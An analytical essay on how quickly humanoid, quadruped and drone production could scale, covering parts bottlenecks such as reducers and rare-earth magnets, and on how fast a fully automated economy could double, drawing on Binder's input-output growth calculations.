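The trend for humanoids is the least reliable. If output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, nearly as many as the 90 million cars now made each year. Denain and Rivière don't expect that. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, so present sales are a poor guide to how many a factory would buy to do useful work.

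Less than 18% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000 robots, went to manufacturing and logistics, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). Entertainment took 33.6%, data collection and research 27%, and services such as guiding visitors 19%. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that the number actually working is in the low thousands.

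Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because customers use these robots for inspection and security, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. But their 2025 total of 81,000 quadrupeds may be too high. They credit the Chinese maker Unitree with about 40% of the market, which would be more than 32,000 quadrupeds in one year. Unitree's prospectus lists 33,294 sold in total from 2023 through 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Either Unitree's share is well below 40% or manufacturers made far fewer than 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025.

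### Robots shipped and robots promised

Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast as before. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, implying a doubling time of about seven months.

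Other counts differ because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. A third firm's market shares, given in Zhang (2026), *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, imply about 19,000.

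Zhang also reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Reaching that total would require fourth-quarter output almost four times the third quarter's, unless the total includes cheap consumer models. PrimeBOT, which makes such models, produced 5,000 in two weeks, priced from about $3,000. Including them would raise the total quickly, but few of them can load a machine.

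News about individual makers often mixes the number of robots delivered with the number a factory could eventually make, so the table lists them separately. AgiBot's figures come from Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Unitree's total comes from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). UBTech's 2025 sales come from ChinaTechNews' *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026), and its 2026 sales come from Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Figure's output comes from TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026).

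| Maker | Made or shipped | Capacity or target |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026; 20,000 made in total by September | – |
| Unitree | Over 5,500 shipped in 2025; about 18,000 made in total by August 2026 | – |
| UBTech | 1,079 full-size humanoids sold in 2025; 921 in the first half of 2026 | Over 10,000 a year in Liuzhou |
| Figure | Over 1,000 of its current model made by October 2026 | 12,000 a year |
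| 1X | First robots go to its own staff | 10,000 a year; over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027 |
| Tesla | "Early production" since October 2026 | 1 million a year |
| Agility | None sold in the first half of 2026 | 10,000 a year |

Robots that have been built may not have reached a customer. Unitree had sold 5,632 humanoids by the end of 2025 and shipped about 5,900 in the first half of 2026. The rest of its 18,000 robots, more than 6,000, were presumably in stock, in use at the company or sold over the summer.

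UBTech's market share implies that it shipped about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, several times its sales in the first half. A new series of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions accounted for much of the increase. The company expects to ship only 5,000 of its industrial Walker S robots in 2026. Leju, whose Kuavo robots load parts for bearings at ZhaoFeng, isn't among the five largest makers in Counterpoint's ranking, so it can't have shipped more than about 800 robots in the quarter.

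The American figures are mostly plans. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line in Fremont, California, that could make a million robots a year, and that Elon Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. He hopes to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026). But Tesla's update to shareholders contains no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026).

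Figure raised its production rate from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At that rate, it would make 8,760 robots a year if the line never stopped, but nearly a fifth of the robots fail their final check the first time. Figure uses many of the others for its own research and data collection. Agility has an order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related company and the robots ship in 2027.

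### The parts that run out first

A motor spins fast but weakly, so each large joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that makes the movement slower and stronger. Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each part with the number in one low- to mid-range humanoid. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the kind used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Each robot needs six, so this is enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Suppliers also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows, and at four per robot these are also enough for about 500,000.

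The same calculation gives higher ceilings for other parts:

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year from present supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Strengthen load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Strengthen joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave gears | Fit into tight joints such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure twisting force | 1,250,000 |
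| High-resolution encoders | Measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | Turn rotation into a lighter push | 2,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings are no obstacle. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

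These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get every part on the market. The true limits are lower because industrial arms need reducers too. But public data on these suppliers are scarce, and some output probably goes uncounted, which would raise the limits. Humanoid production hasn't reached them yet. If every humanoid used this parts list, production at the third-quarter 2026 rate would use about 13% of the planetary reducers.

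Suppliers can also expand. Reducers need precision only in micrometres, rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider it a reasonable minimum for output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with present plans. If demand surged, they find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They are optimistic partly because new Chinese suppliers accept lower margins and work close to their customers. One of these suppliers, Leaderdrive, has roughly tripled its share of China's market for strain-wave gears since 2018, according to the newsletter thebodyproblem. But the machine tools that cut such parts often have foreign controls, and two Japanese firms and Germany's Siemens still hold 69% of the Chinese market for these controls.

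McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists strain-wave gears among the parts most likely to run short, because each new production line needs special tooling and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve a supplier. It rates production of cycloidal reducers as easier to expand. Denain and Rivière rank the two parts in the opposite order because they count how many of each suppliers make now, whereas McKinsey judges how hard it is to make more. Strain-wave gears could therefore be plentiful at first and scarce a few years later.

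McKinsey sees an even greater risk for roller screws, which have few substitutes and come from a few specialised firms with long delivery times. Sensors that measure force and twist in all directions are also difficult to supply because they need very precise calibration, little of which is automated so far. Car makers hardly use these sensors, so the humanoid industry can't draw on existing mass production as it can for motors and batteries.

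For now, suppliers have little reason to build large plants. They want orders for several years ahead, which robot makers can't promise while the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. If demand surged, suppliers would probably commit to new plants within months, but building them would still take time.

### Magnets and export licences

Magnet supply could limit robot production even though the world's output of motors looks ample in these comparisons. The strongest motors contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and does 90% of the refining and magnet processing, according to McKinsey. Recent changes to export licensing have already disrupted supplies, and Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

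Electric cars already use the same type of magnet in large numbers, so the first few million humanoids probably wouldn't exhaust the supply. The danger is that a government can withhold export licences, however small the order. A company outside China that winds its own motors, as 1X does in California, may still have to import the magnets. It could switch to weaker magnets, but its motors would be heavier for the same strength, which is a serious disadvantage in a walking robot.

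Export limits would also affect countries differently. Chinese companies made nearly all the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and many of their suppliers are in the same industrial districts. If China restricted exports, American output might almost stop while world output fell only slightly.

### What better hands would need

Denain and Rivière's calculation assumes a robot with fairly simple hands. They estimate that hands like those of Optimus could triple the need for reducers. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in Optimus's body and 50 more in its hands combined, which makes the total 2.8 times the number in the body. Denain and Rivière give about 50 for each hand, but McKinsey's lower count fits their estimate better.

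Adding hands would increase demand for very small gears, but it wouldn't triple the need for every kind of reducer, because fingers don't use thigh gearboxes. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for strain-wave gears implies 12 per robot. If each of the 50 hand actuators also needed one, a robot would need 62, and the present supply of 12 million a year would be enough for only about 190,000 robots. Even this estimate may be too high, since suppliers that make gears for wrists may not be able to make them small enough for fingers.

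Robot makers have ways around this. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes hands in which motors pull on tendons, a design that may need fewer precision gears. Better software can also make up for simpler hands, as the results with plain grippers show, and many warehouse jobs don't require fingers. But a self-expanding economy also needs mechanics and fitters. If those jobs require good hands, the supply of hand parts would limit growth once robots had filled the easier jobs.

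### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after work began on the site. Denain and Rivière consider this a good guide for humanoid robot plants, since car assembly resembles robot assembly more than most other manufacturing does. They expect a new plant built with unlimited money to take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries.

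Converting a car plant saves Western companies a lot of time. An American plant can change over in 6 to 10 months, and Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert 3 million square feet in Louisville to electric vehicle production. Tesla cleared its old car lines at Fremont in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), but it still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production details, which will take longer. 1X equipped its much smaller plant in three months.

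Denain and Rivière estimate floor area from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon. They assume it can reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet.

RoboFab is a weak basis for this estimate because Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026. UBTech's Liuzhou plant was designed for a similar density, about 0.07 robots per square foot, which would raise the total to about 150 million, but that density is also only planned. The estimate is credible mainly because car plants achieve a similar density in practice, about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

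Denain and Rivière equate 110 million square feet with 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, or 5.5 million square feet each. Tesla has advertised more than 10 million square feet of factory floor there. If that is the right measure, 11 such plants would provide the same total area. The estimate of construction workers might then fall from 40,000 to 22,000, because Denain and Rivière assume 2,000 per plant.

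Their estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants is probably too low. It is based on battery and car factories and implies that each worker makes at least 83 robots a year. 1X has more than 200 staff for a planned 10,000 robots, or about 50 each, and at that rate would need roughly 200,000 people to make ten million. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 gives nearly 800,000. Mass production would surely lower these numbers, and even 800,000 is a small workforce for a global industry. None of the estimates include the people who make the parts.

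### How fast production grew in emergencies

Emergencies have forced other industries to expand suddenly. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after such shocks. The last column converts the faster rate into a doubling time:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
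| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided (FPV) drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

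In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This excludes rubber, which grew much faster from almost nothing, and the drones, whose growth factor was multiplied by only about 1.2. The same range of multipliers would cut the doubling time of quadruped robots to between five and eight months, and that of arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months.

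A robot boom could go faster than this, because a machine that replaces most manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table. Companies could spend almost anything to clear a bottleneck. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, whereas a robot company would have to outbid its rivals for the same gearboxes. Money can also only speed up production so much. The United States needed four years to build up its rubber industry, even with huge government funding and the pressure of war.

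### From 200,000 robots to millions

Denain and Rivière then imagine that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year. Output is on course to reach that level, since the annual rate of about 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026 would slightly exceed 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months.

Applying the wartime speed-up for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This range looks too high because it multiplies an already fast growth rate, and its upper end requires output to grow more than fivefold every year, which no industry in the table managed. Starting from 200,000, three years of growth would give 1.4 million humanoids at the rate of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the rate of American fighters, and 18 million at the rate of American tanks.

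The final estimates, which take parts and factories into account, are lower too. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full production. By the end of 2030, yearly output might reach:

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
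| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can expand sooner because it doesn't depend on large factories. Ukraine's began in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million drones a year. The upper estimates for humanoids depend on the supply of reducers, and building more than 15 million a year would probably require giving them simple hands.

The lowest range may not need a surge. JPMorgan forecasts that humanoid sales will rise from 18,000 in 2025 to 1.75 million in 2030, according to The Business Times' *Unitree Robotics surges 629% after US$904 million Shanghai IPO*. That means doubling every nine months for five years. Because this is a forecast of sales, it will be wrong if the robots don't become useful enough to buy in such numbers.

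### A billion a year from car plants?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a far higher estimate. He thinks output could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years if companies converted the world's car factories, though he says it could also take much longer.

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by about 20% each time output doubles. Todd estimates that a thousandfold increase in output would therefore cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. If the robot lasted three years and worked day and night, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Billions of people do physical work, so Todd expects demand for around a billion robots a year once robots can replace them.

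Todd estimates capacity by weight. The world makes 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If converted car plants produced half that weight in humanoids, at about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion.

This assumes that a plant can make more than nine humanoids in place of each car. With Denain and Rivière's floor areas, it could make only about 0.9, and all the world's car assembly plants would produce roughly 80 million robots a year. This factor of ten accounts for most of the disagreement. Weight is a good measure of the steel and plastic a factory handles, but assembly time depends more on the number of parts and connections. A humanoid has dozens of actuators, and UBTech's has more than 2,000 screws. Robots take up less room than cars, so a well-planned line could probably make more than 0.9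 per car, but nine seems very optimistic.

Parts are a greater problem for Todd's route. Building a billion humanoids a year, each with six planetary reducers, would take 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times the present supply. Converting car makers' gearbox plants would help, since they have machine tools and workers who know how to cut gears. But a 2,000-fold increase is far beyond the 10- to 30-fold increase that Denain and Rivière find plausible in about three years. Raising output from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require it to double every five months throughout, slightly faster than synthetic rubber production grew during the war.

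Todd says that a particular part, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck. A reader of his essay argued that suppliers limit a large plant's output more often than the plant itself does, that every robot needs long calibration, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Figure's procedure supports the point about calibration, since each of its robots must pass more than 80 tests and repeat exercises such as squats thousands of times. But 20 years already looks too pessimistic for building the robots, since AgiBot had made 20,000 by September 2026, even if few of them do skilled work.

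The two estimates also differ in who runs the expansion. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers throughout. Todd guesses that a superintelligent AI could make production grow two to ten times faster than it ever has. If that guess is right, his five-year estimate would seem less far-fetched.

### The robots that Epoch leaves out

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots. They expect these to matter a great deal eventually, but only after companies have put large numbers of capable robots to work. Today's examples are modest, with 1X's humanoids stocking parts for the people who assemble the robots and UBTech's robots carrying boxes.

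Robots could take over final assembly quickly once they were good enough at it. At 5 million humanoids a year, two months' output would outnumber the workers needed to make ten million a year, even at RoboFab's staffing level. But the main limit is the supply of parts, not assembly labor, so robots would speed up production more by cutting gears, calibrating sensors and building the next reducer plant. The shortage of parts would not begin to ease until robots had learned those jobs.

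## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

In an economy where robots did every job, growth would depend on how quickly the existing machines, factories and power stations could make a second set of themselves. Calculations from government statistics on industry's equipment and output suggest that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. At its 2025 pace, the world's stock of industrial robots would take about eight years to double.

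### Two rough estimates

Forethought begins with American manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines to add about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. (Forethought's text mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, it would equal the existing stock after 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years.

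This is strictly a payback time, the time capital needs to produce as much value as it cost. If new machines start producing at once, the stock grows by 48% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of the stock wears out each year and some output goes to replacing it, growth falls to 38% and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years, so two years is still a reasonable estimate of the doubling time from the data.

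Forethought then adjusts the figure. New factories can take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out the cost of labour. Forethought expects the gain from running factories around the clock to outweigh that cost, and thinks highly capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments bring its estimate to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the assumed management gain, which is much larger than the 12 to 15% Damon Binder expects from better-run plants. A 15% gain would shorten 2.1 years only to about 1.8, not counting any benefit from night shifts.

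The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid could earn what it cost to build. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot would work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months.

Forethought lengthens this estimate to one or two years, for two reasons. First, the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, that year's robots have to cover the whole cost, so the charge per robot is ten times as high. Second, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks. Forethought then allows for AI taking over the planning and engineering, which might halve the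 cost of a robot, and brings the estimate back to about a year.

A robot's wage is also a poor guide to growth because it depends on the other capital the robot works with. A welder earns $40,000 because he has a workshop, a power supply and steel to work with. A million extra robots without workshops would produce very little. Robots can pay for themselves in months while the economy takes much longer to double, because most of what it has to copy is other capital, such as workshops and power supplies.

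Both estimates come out near one year, but this is only mildly reassuring because each required several guesses. Forethought puts less weight on the robot estimate, and it credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory estimate, so Binder's own result is not an independent check on the latter. Forethought ends its appendix more cautiously than it begins, saying it expects the first real-world doublings to take "a few years" and noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

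### The growth formula

A better estimate requires following the purchases through the whole economy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to do this in the 1930s with input-output tables. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates this rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, from American input-output tables.

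The calculation uses three tables, each with a row for every product and a column for every industry. Table *A* lists the inputs that an industry uses up for each unit of output, such as the electricity in a ton of aluminium. Table *B* lists the capital it needs for each unit of yearly output, such as smelters and buildings. Table *D* lists how much of that capital it has to replace each year. If *x* is the list of what every industry produces in a year, the economy can grow at a rate *g* when

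(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* ≥ *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, so that *Ix* is simply *x*. The left side is what remains of each product after industries have used up their inputs and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital they need to expand at the rate *g*. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies this for every product at once. In that mix, all industries grow in step.

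A small example has only two industries, with machines as the only kind of capital:

| To make one unit a year of | Machines needed as capital | Energy used up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 3 | 0 |

Suppose this economy makes 100 machines a year. This takes 100 machines, plus another 60 to produce the 20 units of energy required, for a total stock of 160. If 5% of the stock wears out each year, 8 of the 100 new machines are replacements and 92 are additions. The growth rate *g* is 92/160, or 0.575 a year, so the economy doubles in 1.2 years. Equivalently, *g* is annual output per machine minus the wear rate, or 1/1.6 − 0.05.

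If making 100 machines a year also takes robots worth 10 machines, the stock is 170 and the growth rate falls only to 0.54. Robots are then a small part of what the economy has to copy, so their price has little effect. But if they cost ten times as much, the stock is 260, the growth rate falls to 0.33 and doubling takes 2.1 years.

As with claims of self-copying, the growth rate in this example depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. If someone else supplied the energy for free, the machine makers alone could grow at 0.95 a year and double in under nine months. This may explain part of the gap between Binder's results and those of the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says that factories can usually double their capital within a few weeks to a few months, and that an economy able to manufacture its own labour might double every month or so.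 A single plant may well produce machinery worth as much as itself that quickly, but its suppliers, power stations and roads also have to double, and some of them need far more capital per dollar of output.

### What the American figures give

Binder's tables cover 398 industries in 2017, the latest year with this much detail. He counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings. He also includes $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because industry could not run without them. He treats the economy as closed, so in effect it has to make whatever American firms now import.

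He then replaces the workers. A robot body costs $30,000, runs day and night and does the work of about four full-time employees. Every replaced worker, manual or not, also needs computing. The results depend on how intensively factories run:

| How factories run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
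| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week without a stop | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Each cell gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. The bottom row is a theoretical maximum, because machines would still have to stop for maintenance such as relining furnaces and replacing worn cutting tools. He assumes that a machine in constant use lasts as many years as it does now. If machines instead wore out in proportion to their output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower in the third row and 0.09 lower in the fourth.

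In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, which is why their cost hardly matters in the middle column. A tenfold increase in this cost cuts the growth rate by about 40% in Binder's own table, so he goes too far in writing that it would not affect growth significantly.

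The tenfold case is also plausible. A robot that took four times as long as a person to do a task, like the remotely controlled arm in Positronic's test, would replace one employee instead of four, so its labour would cost four times as much. Good hands would raise the cost further, because the best ones now cost more than Binder allows for the whole body.

Computing is even less certain. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are enough to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the central figure, one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, would replace about 130 workers. Computing would then cost about 54 cents per working hour at the rental price he assumes. The best language model in Playground's recent test of robot tasks used about $115 of computing in half an hour, or more than 400 times as much per hour.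 This is a poor measure of the eventual cost, because it is a retail price, dedicated robot models are far cheaper to run, and the cost of a given level of AI has been falling quickly. But growth near the rates in the middle column requires AI that is both more capable and much cheaper than today's best robot controllers.

Other rich countries' tables give similar results. With free labour and factories running as they do now, the rates for 16 countries range from 0.39 a year in Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (doubling in 1.0 years). Binder also calculated rates for Britain and Ireland but excluded them because of data problems. He found no reliable tables for China, which makes most of the world's robots, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

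### Waiting for factories to open

All these figures leave out construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a machine or building and getting its first useful output. A fast-growing economy loses more from this delay than a slow-growing one, because the same materials could have produced more elsewhere in the meantime.

For a single industry, the effect follows from a short equation. Suppose capital produces *r* times its own value in new capital each year, but each new unit takes *L* years to come into use. What comes into use today is what the smaller economy of *L* years ago produced. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so

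*g* = *r* · exp(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it by trial and error. The table does this for *r* = 0.8, close to Binder's round-the-clock result, and for capital that is ten times as productive:

| Lag | Doubling time at *r* = 0.8 | Doubling time at *r* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
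| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

Construction lags matter more the faster the economy would otherwise grow. A six-month lag adds four months to the doubling time at *r* = 0.8 but more than triples it at *r* = 8. With a one-year lag, making capital ten times as productive speeds up growth only 3.3 times. A forecast that better technology will cut doubling times to weeks therefore needs an explanation of how construction time would shrink as well.

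Binder finds a similar result with the full tables. With factories running round the clock, a six-month lag for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49. Adding a half-year lag for equipment to the two-year lag for buildings lowers it only slightly more, to 0.46.

The average lag for materials is about half the construction time, because builders pour the foundations at the start and install the last machines just before opening. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days to build, so its average lag was about three months. Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months.

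In a later, more detailed version, Binder gives each industry its own lag and counts only the time the work itself takes. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, although customers now wait years for one because of the queue. Leaving out the queue is right for an economy in which transformer plants grow as fast as everything else, but it would be wrong for the first few years. He also assumes that permits and other official procedures take no time. Some delays remain, since concrete has to harden and an advanced chip spends about three months in production. With these lags, the growth rate is 0.68 a year, which means doubling in about 12 months.

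### Methods that suit fast growth

In the calculation so far, the robots work exactly as American industry did in 2017, with the same buildings and equipment. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and growth was slow. Binder then calculates what would happen if an automated economy chose its methods again, using only existing technology.

The simplest change is to cut what mines and factories pay for only because they employ humans, such as office blocks, canteens, payroll departments and vehicle cabs. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder trusts this change most, and it is hard to object to in principle, but some of the spending shares behind it are guesses, such as how much of a firm's legal and accounting work exists only because it has employees.

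Buildings and equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A building that lasts 30 years makes sense when money earns 5% a year. In an economy that doubles every year, output is about a billion times larger after 30 years, so the building's last decades of service are worth almost nothing. It's better to put up a less durable building and use the saved steel for another factory. Under his more ambitious assumptions, this change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, mostly through cheaper buildings.

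There is little evidence for those assumptions. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much lighter engineers could make each type of capital, and he says the estimates are not based on empirical data. Foundations still have to carry their load, and a furnace lining that is too thin fails. Weaker equipment may also break down more often, which would add to the repair work that is hardest for robots.

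Cheap labour also favours using more workers instead of buying labour-saving machinery. On Binder's figures, robots and computing replace an employee for about 8% of the present wage. In his model, machinery per unit of output falls by more than half in half of all industries. He warns against taking these results too seriously, since they extend what economists know about small wage changes to an enormous one.

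American industry used less machinery in the past, so old statistics offer a different test. Binder calculated the growth rate with free labour from tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. Industry raised output per worker by giving each worker more equipment, and that equipment now takes longer to reproduce. If labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery can be the better choice.

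He therefore let the model choose, product by product, between the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 products are similar enough across the years to compare. A ton of aluminium is much the same as it was, but there is no 1947 recipe for a computer chip, so chips and robots always come from 2017. The main results, with round-the-clock running and shortened lags, are:

| Methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
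|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods unchanged | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other costs of employing people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Old methods for the products that are easiest to compare, without the costs of employing people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 products, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

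Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The fourth row has better support than the two rows with the fastest growth because it is based on physical quantities, such as tons and kilowatt-hours, and on methods that factories have used.

Old methods also require more skill from the robots. Workers in a 1947 mill judged the heat of the metal, shifted awkward loads and freed jammed equipment, and today's robots are poor at such varied manual work. Eric Drexler favours the opposite approach, with long lines of simple specialised machines. His comparison assumes that general-purpose robots are slow and expensive, while Binder's assumes a cheap robot that works as well as a person. If robots turn out to be clumsy, labour-heavy methods would offer a smaller gain, and an automated economy would stay closer to the equipment of 2017.

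### If some jobs still need people

Full automation is the most important assumption, but Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that someone will have automated those tasks too by then.

Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each, so by this argument there are about five years to automate the hardest jobs. The argument also holds only if the people with free time can do the work. An office worker may learn to load a machine in a day, but repairing a chemical plant takes years of training. If the last 5% of the work is skilled repair that only existing mechanics can do, the shortage begins long before production has grown 20-fold.

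The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which such tasks, which they call "weak links", hold back everything else. When tasks depend on each other, doing more of one can't make up for too little of another, just as extra bricks are no use without mortar. As machines take over most tasks, output comes to depend on the few that people still do, and people improve slowly. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without the acceleration.

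This result differs so sharply from Binder's because the two calculations cover different things. Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation spreads from task to task, while Binder considers what happens once every task in heavy industry is automated. He also counts only physical output, so a shortage of human doctors or teachers wouldn't slow his economy, though it would hold back an economy-wide measure of output. Jones and Tonetti describe their paper as very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the speed of automation, which they consider the paper's weakest point. Their numbers are therefore a poor forecast. But the mechanism they describe is real, and it applies to factories whenever a machine has to wait for a human mechanic.

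Binder accepts that growth could be slow if full automation never happens, but regards whether it will happen as a question about technology rather than economics. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thought the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair because the tables contain no information about when robots will be able to do tasks such as repairing a pump.

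### If owners spend some of the output

The maximum rates also require the economy to reinvest all its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

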